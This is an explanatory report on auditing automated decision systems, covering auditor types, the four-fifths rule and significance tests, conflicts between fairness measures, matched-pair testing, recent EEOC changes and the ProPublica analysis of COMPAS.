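# Auditing Automated Decisions: What Regulators and Independent Auditors Can Find, and Who Checks the Auditors

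## What is an audit of an automated decision, and who carries one out?

An algorithmic audit examines an automated decision system against stated criteria and reports the findings to someone who can act on them. An automated decision system is software that makes decisions about people, or produces scores or recommendations that influence such decisions. Employers use these systems to sort job applications, welfare agencies to select claimants for fraud investigation, and social media companies to choose which posts each user sees. The people who audit them range from a company's own staff to journalists and government inspectors, and they differ a good deal in what they can see and what they can do about problems they find.

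### An example: software that scores job applicants

Suppose a company gets 1,000 applications for 20 jobs. Software reads each CV and gives it a score from 0 to 100, and a recruiter reads only the 100 CVs with the highest scores. Nobody reads the other 900, and most of those applicants will never learn that they were rejected because of their score.

Developers usually build a tool like this by collecting the CVs of past applicants, marking which of those people the company hired, and running a statistical procedure to find the features associated with being hired. If managers favoured men for years, features that are more common on men's CVs will raise an applicant's score, even if the software never receives the applicant's sex. Something like this happened at Amazon, which abandoned a hiring algorithm after an internal review found that it discriminated against women. The case made headlines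 in 2018, and *Who Audits the Auditors?* (2022), a survey of people who work in algorithmic auditing, cites it as an exception because companies rarely disclose what their internal audits find. A scoring tool can also be bad because it ranks people on things that have little to do with the job.

### The parts of an audit

*Guidelines for auditing management systems* (2026), from the international standards body ISO, defines an audit as a "systematic, independent and documented process" for gathering evidence and judging how far it meets a set of criteria. ISO wrote the guidelines for management systems, such as a factory's quality controls, but any audit of software also has a target, a criterion, evidence, a report, and someone able to act on the report.

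The target of an audit has to be specific, such as the version of the scoring tool that the company used for its warehouse jobs from January to June, rather than "AI in hiring" in general. Birhane, Steed and colleagues (2024) applied this test when they reviewed the field in *AI auditing*, and left out studies of models that researchers had trained only to study them.

Auditors need the criterion before they start because it determines what information they must collect, as ISO/IEC's *Conformity assessment* (2020) notes in its definition of an audit. For the hiring tool, the criterion might be that equally qualified women and men should have the same chance of reaching the top 100. It might instead be the vendor's own claim that high scorers turn out to be better workers. A tool could meet one criterion and fail the other. The choice of criterion is often contested. A review of a recent book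 on the subject, HASTAC's *Auditing AI* (2026), recounts the case of LYFT (Life Years from Transplant), a system for deciding which patients should get a kidney first. Auditors measured how its results differed by age, gender, geography and race, and their findings set off an argument about who deserves the chance to live longer, which measurement could inform but not settle.

An auditor of the hiring tool could examine past scores and the CVs behind them, interview recruiters, or submit invented applications. *Can AI be Auditable?* (2025) counts documentation and system logs as part of what makes a system auditable. If the company deleted its scores each month, an auditor would have little to check. Auditors generally work from samples because time and money are limited.

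The audit report should let readers judge the work. Under ISO's guidelines, auditors should record any significant obstacles they met and any unresolved disagreements with the audited organisation. However, *Audit Cards* (2025) examined published evaluations of AI systems and found that most omitted important context, such as the evaluators' backgrounds, their conflicts of interest, and how much access they had to the system.

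Last, someone must be able to act on the findings. The company could withdraw the tool, a regulator could order changes, or a court could hear a claim from a rejected applicant. Diakopoulos (2026) stresses in *Auditing AI Behavior* that an audit supplies information but does not guarantee that anyone will use it. Birhane and colleagues found that audits of AI seldom led to consequences such as a product recall, a redesign or a new rule.

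Eleven authors published *Auditing AI* with MIT Press in 2026 as the Marquand House Collective. The book defines an audit as "a rigorous and systematic evaluation of the core claims, expectations, or standards" that pertain to an AI system (quoted by Diakopoulos). This broad definition does not mention independence. Danaé Metaxa, one of the eleven, gave a narrower account in Penn Engineering's interview *Opening AI's Black Box* (2026), saying that an AI audit probes a system from outside, without direct access to its internals and typically without the owner's cooperation. Amazon's review of its own algorithm would fit the book's definition but not Metaxa's. The broader definition is more useful for discussing law because legally required audits usually involve the owner's cooperation.

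Birhane and colleagues accept an audit by a company's own employees if they are separate enough from the team that built the system, or if the audit process is distinct from the engineering. Diakopoulos prefers to call the exercise an "evaluation" or "assurance" when the product team does the checking.

### Tests, impact assessments and certificates

Companies do several things that resemble audits. The most common is an internal test, in which the developers of the hiring tool measure, for example, how often its scores agree with recruiters' choices. Such a test need not involve a pass mark or an independent person. An audit may include tests, but the auditor also compares the results with a requirement.

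An impact assessment is a document that an organisation writes about its own system, often before using it, to work out whom the system might affect and how. Raji, Xu and colleagues (2022), in *Outsider Oversight*, describe such assessments as more open-ended and less strictly defined than audits. The company might consider whether scoring would discourage older applicants, and what trade-offs it is making by using the tool at all. Before the tool is in use, the answers are largely forecasts. Laws and policies do not clearly separate assessments from audits. The German Marshall Fund's *AI Audit-Washing and Accountability* warns that a legal provision that refers to an "audit" may mean either a self-assessment of this kind or a rigorous review by independent people with access to the data.

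A certificate states that something met a set of requirements. It may be based on an audit, but an audit can end in failure, while a certificate records only a pass and leaves out the details. Companies can publicise any flattering result in much the same way. Raji and colleagues mention Clearview AI, a facial recognition company that advertised itself as "100% accurate" across demographic groups by a civil liberties organisation's method of measurement. At the time, it faced legal action over a matter separate from accuracy, how it had obtained its images of people's faces.

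### Who does the auditing

The table sorts auditors by their relationship to the audited organisation, meaning the company or public body whose system they examine.

| Kind of audit | Who does it | Access | Motive | Powers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Internal | The organisation's own staff | Potentially everything | To find faults early and limit legal risk | Can recommend changes; managers decide |
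| Commissioned | An outside firm that the organisation chooses and pays | What the contract allows | Fees; the client's need to satisfy a law or its customers | Few beyond the contract |
| Unsolicited | Researchers, journalists or campaigners with no contract | Often only what the public or an ordinary user can see | Research or the public interest | Publicity; evidence for lawsuits and regulators |
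| Regulatory | A public authority | What the law lets it demand | To enforce the law | Orders and penalties, where the law provides them |
| State audit office | The public body that audits government itself, such as a court of audit | Government records | To account for how government works and spends | Usually a public report to the legislature |

Internal auditors are well placed to get a fault repaired, but they depend on the people they criticise. Raji and colleagues point to Google, which dismissed researchers on its internal AI team and blocked them from publishing criticism of large language models. NTIA, a US government agency that advises on telecommunications and information policy, observed that organisations may be more forgiving of themselves than outsiders would be. It also noted that staff can be less frank in internal reviews when there is pressure to open those reviews to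 outside scrutiny.

A commissioned auditor is somewhat independent of the company, but the company may still control what the public learns. HireVue, which sells software for screening job candidates, hired the consultancy ORCAA, whose auditors read HireVue's documentation and interviewed people inside and outside the company. *Who Audits the Auditors?* recounts that critics then accused HireVue of misrepresenting the results and of making people sign a non-disclosure agreement before they could see the report.

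Outsiders without a contract choose their own questions. The Center for Democracy & Technology's *Assessing AI* (2025) treats that freedom as necessary for exposing risks and pressing companies to address them. But these outsiders have limited access. A journalist could send invented CVs to the company in the example, but could not see how the tool had scored the real 1,000 applicants. Outsiders also risk retaliation from the companies they study.

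Regulators can often compel organisations to hand over information that a journalist could only request, but they have limited staff. Raji and colleagues looked at inspection schemes in other fields, from nursing homes to children's toys, and found that public inspectors tended to act on complaints or signs of risk rather than visit everyone. A state audit office would become involved if the employer were a government department.

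### The trouble with "third-party"

The common phrase "third-party audit" has no fixed meaning. Suppose the vendor of the hiring tool selects and pays a firm to audit the tool. *Who Audits the Auditors?* would call this a second-party audit, because it defines a third party as having no contract with the company. *From Transparency to Accountability and Back* (2024) would call the same firm an "external" auditor, and keeps "third-party" for regulators, journalists and others whom the company did not hire. Birhane and colleagues would class the firm as internal because it has a contract. They also class as internal the "independent auditors" that the European Union's Digital Services Act, a law on online platforms, requires the largest platforms to engage.

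Raji and colleagues report an older convention under which the firm could well be a third party, meaning an ostensibly independent body engaged specifically to do the audit. That convention does not count the work of journalists and academics as auditing. Standards also differ on how to classify regulators. ISO/IEC lists regulators who protect consumers among its examples of second parties, because they represent users' interests, while ISO's 2026 guidelines place regulatory authorities among third parties.

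The label matters because companies advertise with it. pymetrics, another seller of candidate-screening software, contracted two academics, Wilson and Mislove, to inspect its code and test its performance on deliberately biased data. They published their method and full results at a research conference. Many members of that research community still objected in an open letter, because pymetrics was marketing the study as a "third-party audit" although it had paid for the work and several of its employees were co-authors. Laws that require a "third-party" or "independent" audit generally let the audited company choose and pay the auditor. Asking who picked the auditor, who paid, and who could stop publication is safer than relying on the label.

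### From paired testers to algorithm audits

Some of this confusion arose because computing took the word "audit" from both accounting and the testing of landlords and employers for discrimination.

Activists in the United States began such tests in the 1940s, according to *AI Auditing*, a university lecture by Head and Metaxa. In the basic design, called a matched pair, two testers of different races but similar age, appearance and story ask about the same flat, and each records how the landlord responds. One pair proves little, because the landlord may have treated the testers differently for reasons other than race. Over hundreds of pairs, a consistent gap in treatment is evidence of discrimination. In the 1970s the US Department of Housing and Urban Development funded large studies of this kind, which documented discrimination against Black renters and buyers across the country and influenced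 federal policy (Vecchione, Barocas and Levy, 2021, *Algorithmic Auditing and Social Justice*).

Even carefully matched testers differ from each other, and those who expect discrimination may behave in ways that provoke it. Researchers therefore moved towards written applications, where they could change one detail and keep the rest the same. In the best-known study, the economists Bertrand and Mullainathan answered over 1,300 newspaper job advertisements in Boston and Chicago, sending four invented CVs to each employer. CVs with white-sounding names were 50% more likely to get a callback than those with Black-sounding names.

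In *Auditing Algorithms*, Sandvig, Hamilton and colleagues (2014) proposed applying this method to software and called the result "algorithm audits". Their opening example was SABRE, the flight reservation system that American Airlines launched in 1960 and that travel agents across the country were using by the mid-1970s. Agents tended to book the first flight on the screen, and American ranked its own flights first, even when they were longer and more expensive. Rival airlines compiled records of what SABRE displayed, which Metaxa regards as one of the earliest AI audits. They had a target, evidence and a regulator who could act, but no agreed criterion. American's president, Robert Crandall, took advantage of this, testifying that favouring American's flights was "the competitive raison d'etre" for building SABRE. In 1984 the US Civil Aeronautics Board responded with a rule requiring the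 owners of reservation systems to disclose, to anyone who asked, how they ranked flights and what weight they gave each factor.

Sandvig and colleagues described five ways to audit a platform: read its code, survey its users, send it automated queries, create fake accounts, or recruit people to act as testers. They doubted that reading the code alone would reveal much, since programmers don't write explicit instructions to discriminate illegally, and the harm may appear only when the code runs on real data. They also expected algorithm audits to be more combative than the housing studies, which estimated how common discrimination was among landlords in general and so posed little threat to any one landlord. An algorithm audit usually names a single company, which is likely to fight back.

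The authors admitted that they were stretching the word "audit", and others have used it even more broadly. Vecchione and colleagues observed that by 2021 people were applying it to almost any empirical study of an algorithm, including studies unrelated to discrimination.

Anyone who relies on an audit of the hiring tool therefore needs to know what the audit could have revealed, and whether the auditor did the work properly and reported it truthfully. Even the careful CV experiments usually stop at the callback. Vecchione and colleagues cite a review of more than 100 studies of racial discrimination in hiring, of which only 13 followed applicants as far as a job offer. The reviewers found substantial further discrimination after the callback. Under ISO's guidelines, auditors who work separately should reach similar conclusions in similar circumstances, but nobody can know whether they would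 until someone repeats the work. In finance, public bodies such as the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board in the United States inspect the auditors. For automated decisions, there remains the question of who inspects the auditors and who checks those inspectors.

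## How does an audit measure discrimination and error?

Auditors usually measure discrimination by comparing groups. They count how often an automated decision system gives the favourable decision to men and to women, or to people of different races. If they can find out which decisions were right, they also count the system's mistakes about each group. They can also send the system pairs of applications that differ only in a trait such as sex. The same system can do well on one of these measures and badly on another, so the audit's result can depend on which one the auditor picks.

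### Selection rates and the four-fifths rule

A group's selection rate is the share of its members who receive the favourable decision. Its impact ratio is that rate divided by the rate of the most selected group. Gerchick, Encarnación and colleagues (2025), in *Auditing the Audits*, illustrate this with 100 men and 100 women who apply for a job. The software advances 50 of the men and 40 of the women:

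Selection rate for men = 50 / 100 = 0.50

Selection rate for women = 40 / 100 = 0.40

Impact ratio for women = 0.40 / 0.50 = 0.80

Under the four-fifths rule, a ratio below 0.8 is a sign of adverse impact, the US employment law term for a practice that disadvantages one group, whether or not anyone intended it. The women's ratio is exactly 0.8, so the software passes. The rule comes from the Uniform Guidelines on Employee Selection Procedures, which US federal agencies adopted in 1978. The Equal Employment Opportunity Commission (EEOC), which enforces federal law against workplace discrimination, includes the guidelines in its regulations (EEOC 2024). The EEOC's *Title VII and AI* (2023) discusses how adverse impact law may apply to hiring tools that use AI.

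The EEOC has called the four-fifths rule "merely a rule of thumb", as Gerchick and colleagues point out. One weakness is that the ratio takes no account of the number of applicants. An auditor can check for this by working out how often luck alone would produce such a gap if the software favoured neither sex. The software advanced 90 of the 200 applicants, or 0.45 of them, and the usual test divides the gap by the amount of random variation to expect:

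z = (0.50 − 0.40) / √(0.45 × 0.55 × (1/100 + 1/100)) ≈ 1.4

Luck would produce a gap this large, in either direction, about 16% of the time. Statisticians conventionally call a result significant when that figure is below 5%, which requires a z of at least about 2, so the evidence here is weak. If the software advanced 500 of 1,000 men and 400 of 1,000 women, the impact ratio would still be 0.80, but z would be about 4.5, and luck would produce such a gap less than once in 100,000 tries.

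With 100 people in each group, the 95% confidence interval for the impact ratio, a range of plausible values, runs from about 0.59 to 1.09. With 1,000 in each, it runs from about 0.73 to 0.88. With the larger groups, the auditor can be confident that the software selects women less often, but still can't tell whether the underlying ratio is above or below 0.8.

The ratio alone can mislead in both directions. Suppose a small firm advances 5 of 10 men and 3 of 10 women. The ratio is 0.6, well below the 0.8 threshold, but one more successful woman would have raised it to that level. A large employer that advances 50% of 10,000 men and 48% of 10,000 women has a ratio of 0.96, yet z is about 2.8, so the difference is probably real. The guidelines let agencies disregard a large gap that rests on small numbers, and treat a smaller gap as adverse impact if it is significant "in both statistical and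 practical terms". If the numbers are too small, agencies can look at a longer period or at the same procedure in similar circumstances elsewhere. US courts have used both the four-fifths rule and significance tests, which sometimes lead to opposite conclusions.

Small groups become a bigger problem when an auditor looks at combinations of traits, such as Asian women or Black men. If 1,000 applicants fall into 14 such groups, the average group has about 71 people, and some may have only a handful. Repeated testing also produces false alarms. If the software treated everyone alike and the auditor made 13 independent comparisons, each with a 5% risk of a false alarm, the chance of at least one would be about 49%. Ferrara (2026), in *Statistical and Structural Approaches to Algorithmic Fairness*, argues that fixed thresholds lead to false alarms in small groups and missed disparities in large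 ones. Ferrara proposes choosing the statistical test according to group size and calculating the smallest disparity the data could reveal. In the first example, with 100 men and 100 women, the gap is statistically significant only if the software advances 36 women or fewer. With 1,000 of each, it is significant if the software advances 456 women, a ratio of 0.91.

The result also depends on which decision counts as favourable. Suppose a welfare agency's software flags 5% of claimants in one group for a fraud investigation and 10% in another. The favourable decision is not to be flagged, which is the outcome for 95% of the first group and 90% of the second. The impact ratio is 0.95, well above four-fifths, even though people in the second group are twice as likely to be flagged.

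Finally, the auditor has to decide which stage of the process to measure. Suppose the software advances 50% of men and 35% of women, a ratio of 0.70, and interviewers then hire 10% of all male applicants and 10% of all female applicants. The whole process shows no disparity even though the software does, but that may not help the women the software rejected. Under the guidelines, the agencies usually look at the whole process first, and if it shows no adverse impact, they do not normally take action over a single stage. One exception is a requirement, such as a minimum height, that courts have already found to be unrelated to similar jobs.

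### Applicants whose sex or race is unknown

Auditors can calculate these ratios only for applicants whose sex or race they know. Suppose an employer's records list 500 applicants as men and 400 as women, and leave the sex of another 100 blank. The software selects 250 of the known men, a rate of 0.50, and 180 of the known women, a rate of 0.45. An audit that leaves out the other 100 would report an impact ratio of 0.90.

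Gerchick and colleagues calculate how far off such a figure could be. They assume that all the people with missing data belong to one group, and consider what would follow if the software had selected none of them or all of them:

selected / (applied + missing) ≤ true selection rate ≤ (selected + missing) / (applied + missing)

If all 100 missing people were women, the women's selection rate would be between 0.36 (180/500) and 0.56 (280/500). Dividing by the men's rate of 0.50 gives an impact ratio between 0.72 and 1.12. (A ratio above 1 means that women were selected at a higher rate than men.) If all 100 were men and the software had selected every one of them, the men's rate would rise to 350/600 and the women's ratio would fall to 0.77.

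An employer should at least know how many of the 100 the software selected, but that number still leaves a wide range of possible impact ratios. If the software selected 30, the ratio would be 0.72 if those 30 were all men and the 70 it rejected were all women, and 1.11 with the sexes reversed. To narrow the range much further, the auditor needs information about the people themselves, for example from a follow-up survey.

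The range of possible selection rates is widest for small groups. If 20 applicants say they belong to a group, the software selects 10 of them, and another 100 applicants don't state their group, the group's true selection rate could be anywhere from 8% to 92%.

Gerchick and colleagues applied their method to New York's published bias audits and found that 70% of the impact ratios could have been below 0.8 if the missing applicants had all come from one group, which they acknowledge is unlikely. The figure fell to 28% when they assumed that those applicants had the same mix of sexes and races as the rest, but they doubt that assumption too. The 70% is therefore best read as the share of results that the missing data leave uncertain, not as an estimate of how many tools fell below 0.8.

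### False positives, false negatives and precision

Selection rates do not show whether the decisions were right. To measure mistakes, an auditor needs to know what actually happened, such as whether a flagged benefit claim really did contain an overpayment. Suppose the welfare agency's software flags claims that it predicts contain one. The auditor can then calculate:

- the false positive rate, which is the share of correct claims that the software flags;
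- the false negative rate, which is the share of overpaid claims that it misses (the rest are the ones it catches, and their share is the detection rate);
- precision, which is the share of flagged claims that really do contain an overpayment.

The false positive rate and precision both concern false alarms. The false positive rate matters to claimants who have done nothing wrong, because it measures how likely the software is to flag people like them. For an investigator with a pile of flagged claims, the more useful measure is precision, the share of those claims that are worth opening.

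Hiring software selects people for a benefit, so a false negative is a good applicant whom the tool rejects, and a false positive is a poor one whom it recommends. A false positive harms the claimant in fraud detection, but in hiring it mainly harms the employer.

The table shows results for two invented groups of 1,000 claimants each. The share of claims that contain an overpayment, known as the base rate, is 50% in group A and 20% in group B.

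| | Group A | Group B |
|---|---|---|
| Overpaid claims | 500 | 200 |
| Correct claims | 500 | 800 |
| Overpaid claims the software flags | 400 | 160 |
| Correct claims the software flags | 100 | 40 |
| Precision | 400 / 500 = 80% | 160 / 200 = 80% |
| Detection rate | 400 / 500 = 80% | 160 / 200 = 80% |
| False positive rate | 100 / 500 = 20% | 40 / 800 = 5% |

It would be true for the agency to say that the software is equally precise for both groups and equally good at finding overpayments in both, and for a campaigner to reply that claimants in group A who had done nothing wrong were four times as likely to face an investigation as those in group B. The software leaves alone 50% of group A and 80% of group B, so the impact ratio is about 0.63, which also supports the campaigner.

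### Why the measures conflict

Better programming would not necessarily remove the conflict. Chouldechova (2017), in *Fair prediction with disparate impact*, showed that it follows from the arithmetic whenever base rates differ. With precision of 80%, every four correct flags come with one false flag, so the number of false flags is a quarter of the number of overpayments caught. In group A, the software catches 400 overpayments, which means 100 false flags among 500 correct claims. In group B, it catches 160, which means 40 false flags among 800 correct claims. Group B has fewer false flags and more correct claims to spread them over. Writing p for the base rate, the general formula is:

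false positive rate = p / (1 − p) × (1 − precision) / precision × detection rate

The false positive rate is 1 × 0.25 × 0.8 = 0.20 for group A and 0.25 × 0.25 × 0.8 = 0.05 for group B. If precision and detection rates are the same in both groups but p differs, the false positive rates must differ too, unless the software makes no false flags or catches nothing.

The agency has to accept a difference between the groups in at least one measure, and Chouldechova sets out the options. The agency could accept unequal false positive rates, as in the table. It could keep precision at 80% in both groups and lower group A's false positive rate to 5%, but by the formula, group A's detection rate would then fall to 20%, and the software would catch 100 of the group's 500 overpayments instead of 400. Or the agency could let precision differ. If the software had a detection rate of 80% and a false positive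 rate of 20% in both groups, it would flag 160 overpaid claims and 160 correct ones in group B, so half of its flags there would be wrong.

Chouldechova suggests that letting precision differ between groups may be the best choice in at least some cases, and that setting a different cut-off score for each group is one way to do it. But some laws restrict this, such as the US Civil Rights Act of 1991, which bars employers from using different cut-off scores for different races or sexes in employment tests.

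The conflict can be serious even when base rates are closer together. Chouldechova used Florida data from the dispute over COMPAS, software that scores how likely defendants are to reoffend. In the data, 51% of Black defendants and 39% of white defendants were recorded as reoffending. To give both groups the same false positive rate and the same precision, the software would have had to miss about 70% of the Black defendants who went on to reoffend.

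Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan (2016), in *Inherent Trade-Offs in the Fair Determination of Risk Scores*, proved a similar result for scores rather than yes-or-no flags. Suppose that, in each group, 30% of the claims with a score of 0.3 turn out to contain an overpayment, 60% of those with a score of 0.6 do, and so on. Researchers call such a score calibrated. The average score in each group must then equal its base rate. Suppose we also want overpaid claims to have the same average score in both groups, which we can call y, and correct claims to have the same average score in both groups, x. With the base rates from the table:

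0.5y + 0.5x = 0.5

0.2y + 0.8x = 0.2

The first equation gives x = 1 − y, and the second gives x = (1 − y) / 4. Both can be true only if y is 1 and x is 0, which means the software gives every overpaid claim a score of 1 and every correct claim a score of 0. If the base rates differ and prediction is imperfect, at least one of the three requirements has to fail.

An auditor who picks a measure therefore makes a value judgement about which mistakes matter most and who should bear them. Chouldechova describes fairness as "a social and ethical concept, not a statistical one". How much harm a mistake does also depends on what happens after the decision. If the agency suspends payments for eight weeks whenever the software flags a claim, claimants with correct claims lose an average of 1.6 weeks of payments in group A and 0.4 weeks in group B. If a flag leads only to a phone call offering help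 with the form, the same false positive rates do much less harm, and the agency might reasonably care more about the detection rate.

An agency can often reduce mistakes in both groups with better data, so the arithmetic doesn't excuse every disparity. It does mean that a report of "no bias" is incomplete unless it names the measure. The people who chose the measure should also explain their choice, preferably before they see the results. Otherwise, they could calculate several measures and publish the most flattering one.

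### Matched-pair tests

If the software gives women lower scores on average, the cause may be their sex, something else more common among women, or a difference in qualifications. An auditor cannot tell which from selection rates alone. A matched-pair test, like those activists ran on landlords, can isolate the effect of sex. The auditor submits two copies of a CV that differ only in details, such as a first name, that indicate the protected trait (a characteristic, such as sex or race, on which the law forbids discrimination).

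Suppose an auditor submits 500 pairs to a hiring tool. It advances both CVs in 150 pairs and neither in 280. In 45 pairs it advances only the man's CV, and in 25 only the woman's. If the tool had no preference, those last 70 pairs should split about evenly, and a standard test compares the actual split with an even one:

z = (45 − 25) / √(45 + 25) ≈ 2.4

Chance alone would produce a split this uneven less than 2% of the time. An auditor who ignored the pairing would see 195 of 500 men's CVs advance and 175 of 500 women's, giving an impact ratio of 0.90 and a z of about 1.3, neither of which would stand out. Pairing makes the test more sensitive because it removes the effect of differences between one CV and the next.

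Matched pairs can also uncover unequal treatment that cancels out overall. Suppose a tool favours women for junior jobs and men for senior ones. In 200 pairs of junior CVs, it advances only the woman's in 30 and only the man's in 10. In 200 pairs of senior CVs, these numbers are reversed. Women and men then have the same overall selection rate, so the impact ratio is exactly 1, yet 80 of the 400 pairs received different decisions for CVs with the same content. Ferrara warns about this kind of cancelling. The auditor has to examine the pairs by type of job to detect it, because across all 400 pairs the tool advances only the woman's CV in 40 and only the man's in 40.

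When auditors test a tool by changing the name on a CV, they should use many names, because a name can suggest a person's age or social class as well as their sex or race. They should also swap one man's name for another's to see how often the tool changes its decision for no good reason. If the tool gives different answers for the same CV, they need to submit each version several times.

Matched-pair tests can miss discrimination caused by something both CVs share, which is a major limitation. Suppose a hiring tool marks applicants down for career breaks. Both CVs in a pair have the break or neither does, so the tool treats them alike and the auditor finds nothing. But if more women than men have taken career breaks, the tool will select a smaller share of women, and this will show in the selection rates of real applicants. Invented CVs may also differ from those the tool usually receives.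 Matched pairs are therefore good evidence of whether software reacts to a trait, but auditors can learn more about its effect on real applicants from group statistics.

Some methods use real records to approximate a matched-pair comparison. The simplest is to adjust for other differences between people. In Chouldechova's data, among defendants with no recorded reoffence, the odds of a high-risk label were 2.6 times as high for Black defendants as for white ones. After adjustment for age, sex, earlier offences and the seriousness of the charge, they were still 1.72 times as high. Ferrara describes a method for testing rankings when the auditor cannot see how they are produced. It removes from both the ranking and the protected trait whatever other known features can explain, then tests whether the remainders are related.

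Such adjustments depend on which differences the auditor treats as legitimate. If the police arrest one group more readily, adjusting for earlier arrests may hide some of the unfairness the auditor is looking for. Unrecorded differences don't affect a matched pair of CVs, because the auditor wrote both.

### From a disparity to unlawful discrimination

A disparity alone does not prove that anyone broke the law. Under the 1978 guidelines, a procedure with an adverse impact counts as discriminatory unless the employer has validated it or meets certain other provisions. To validate a procedure, an employer produces evidence that it measures something important for the job. The evidence can show that higher scores go with better performance, that the test is a fair sample of the work, or that it measures a characteristic the job requires.

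Under the guidelines, evidence that justifies using a test to screen out unsuitable people may not be enough to justify ranking everyone by their scores. The vendor of a CV-ranking tool might show, for example, that applicants who score below 30 out of 100 rarely do well, without showing that an applicant who scores 81 is better than one who scores 79. If a recruiter reads only the top 100 CVs, a difference that small can decide who gets considered.

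Employers should also look for alternatives. If two tools predict performance about equally well, but one has an impact ratio of 0.7 and the other 0.9, under the guidelines the employer should use the second. An auditor who calculates only the impact ratio leaves out validity and alternatives. Similarly, under British and EU law, a rule that puts one group at a disadvantage can be lawful if it is a proportionate way to achieve a legitimate aim.

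Passing the four-fifths test does not make a tool lawful. An employer with a selection-rate ratio of 0.95 may still have rejected one applicant because of her race, which is unlawful even if other applicants of her race did well.

The four-fifths rule may not last in the United States. In October 2026, Law360's *EEOC Poised To Withdraw Disparate Impact Guidance* reported that a proposal to rescind the guidelines had gone to the White House for review. The law firm Seyfarth noted that the EEOC had said very little about its reasons. According to TrustList's *EEOC votes to rescind the Uniform Guidelines and the four-fifths rule* (2026), the commissioners voted 2–1 on December 8 to rescind the rule, but employers remained liable for adverse impact. TrustList is a minor website, so its report is weak evidence for such a large change.

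Another vote on the same day is better documented. NPR's *Trump's EEOC overturns 1966 rule requiring companies to report workers' race* (2026) reports that the commissioners voted 2–1 to stop requiring large companies to report the race, ethnicity and sex of their workers each year. Those reports covered employees rather than applicants, so nobody could use them to calculate a hiring tool's impact ratio. NPR notes that the data was usually not enough to prove discrimination, but that investigators often looked at it first when they opened an inquiry. The EEOC's chair, Andrea Lucas, argues that the agency can still demand such data during an investigation and that companies had misused it to favour some groups. Kalpana Kotagal, who voted against the change, said it would make discrimination harder to prove.

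### When the records are wrong

Error rates depend on the accuracy of the records used to calculate them. Chouldechova's data showed only whether there was a record of a defendant reoffending. According to FBI figures that Chouldechova cites, US police cleared 46% of violent crimes and 19.4% of property crimes, so some defendants whom the data counted as law-abiding had probably committed crimes that nobody traced to them. If the police catch offenders from one group more often than from another, comparing the groups' error rates may be misleading.

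Suppose 20% of benefit claims in each of two groups contain an overpayment. Investigators look closely at the first group and find 80% of its overpayments, but they find only 40% of the second group's. The records will show base rates of 16% and 8%, although the true rates are equal. If the software correctly flags an overpayment that investigators missed, the auditor will count it as a false positive. Software trained on the same records will also tend to give the first group higher scores, and an audit based on those records will appear to confirm the scores.

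Hiring tools are also hard to audit because an employer never learns how the applicants it rejected would have performed. An auditor can count how many recommended applicants performed badly once hired, but cannot calculate the tool's false negative rate, the share of good applicants it rejected, from ordinary records. A welfare agency can estimate what its software misses by investigating a random sample of the claims it did not flag. An employer could interview a random sample of low-scoring applicants, but would have to hire some of them to learn how they perform.

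Audit figures describe groups, so even with perfect records they would not show whether any one decision was right. A tool that ignored every CV and picked 10% of the men and 10% of the women by lottery would have an impact ratio of 1. In group A of the welfare example, 80% of the software's flags were correct, and the other 20% fell on 100 people whose claims were in order. The audit figures would be the same whichever 100 people they were. Someone would have to look at a particular claimant's claim to find out whether that person was one of them.

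## What have audits uncovered, and what have they missed?

In 2016, reporters found that software used in Florida's courts mislabeled Black defendants as likely reoffenders about twice as often as white defendants. This is probably still the best-known finding of any algorithmic audit. Auditors have also found faults other than unequal error rates, including a health score that predicted the wrong thing and a fraud model that was biased in a new direction after its makers adjusted it for fairness. Audits can also miss a great deal. Four forensic laboratories tested their DNA software in ways that arguably met a published standard, yet none used the errors it found to decide which samples the software should not handle.

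### COMPAS and unequal false positives

The reporters worked for ProPublica, a US news organisation, and the software was COMPAS, which produced the reoffending scores in the Florida data that Chouldechova analysed. The company Northpointe sold it, and Broward County used it mainly to help decide whom to release before trial. ProPublica's *How We Analyzed the COMPAS Recidivism Algorithm* explains that the reporters chose Broward because it was a large county in a state with strong open-records laws.

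The reporters never saw the formula behind the COMPAS scores. They got the scores of all 18,610 people whom the county scored in 2013 and 2014 through a public records request, and kept the 11,757 who were scored before trial. They downloaded about 80,000 criminal records and matched them to the scores by name and date of birth. In a random sample of 400 cases, 3.75% of the matches were wrong. They counted people as reoffending if police arrested them for a new offence within two years, leaving out traffic tickets and arrests for missing a court hearing. COMPAS scores run from 1 to 10, and the reporters treated any score of 5 or more, which Northpointe labels medium or high, as a prediction that the person would reoffend.

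| | Black defendants | White defendants |
|---|---|---|
| Did not reoffend | 1,795 | 1,488 |
| Of these, rated medium or high | 805 (45%) | 349 (23%) |
| Reoffended | 1,901 | 966 |
| Of these, rated low | 532 (28%) | 461 (48%) |
| Share of medium or high ratings that proved correct | 63% | 59% |

COMPAS therefore more often overestimated the risk from Black defendants who did not reoffend and underestimated the risk from white defendants who did. The gap remained when the reporters counted only scores of 8 or more as predictions of reoffending, although the false positive rates fell to 16% for Black defendants and 5% for white defendants.

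Northpointe's *Response to ProPublica* rejected the charge of racial bias. The company argued that the reporters' statistics ignored the different rates at which the two groups reoffended, and that its own scores were equally accurate for both. The last row of the table supports Northpointe, while the false positive rates support ProPublica. When base rates differ, a score this imperfect cannot meet both sides' standards of fairness.

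ProPublica had also made a mistake, which came to light three years later. Barenstein (2019), in *ProPublica's COMPAS Data Revisited*, noticed that the reporters had dropped people they could not follow for a full two years, except those who had already reoffended. This left 998 too many reoffenders in the data and raised the reoffending rate from 36.2% to 45.1%. The false positive rates did not change, because they depend only on people who did not reoffend. But precision, the measure behind Northpointe's defence, depends on the number of reoffenders. If COMPAS caught the same share of the remaining reoffenders, its precision for all defendants would fall from 61% to about 52%, meaning that nearly half of its medium and high ratings were wrong.

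Barenstein could find the error because ProPublica had published its data. Other researchers used the same data to study different questions. *The Biased Algorithm* (2019) examined how COMPAS scored Hispanic defendants, whom the original debate had largely ignored. In *The Age of Secrecy and Unfairness in Recidivism Prediction*, researchers tried to work out parts of the secret formula. They disputed some of ProPublica's claims about what it contained and suspected that officials often miscalculated people's scores.

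The audit helped turn some reformers against such tools. Insha Rahman of the Vera Institute of Justice, a research and campaigning organisation, told The Appeal that the institute "really started to sound the alarm" after ProPublica's report. The Appeal's *Criminal Justice Group Drops Support for Pretrial Risk Assessment Tools* reports that another organisation stopped supporting them on the grounds that their data was inherently biased. An estimated 1,000 US counties were using the tools at the time.

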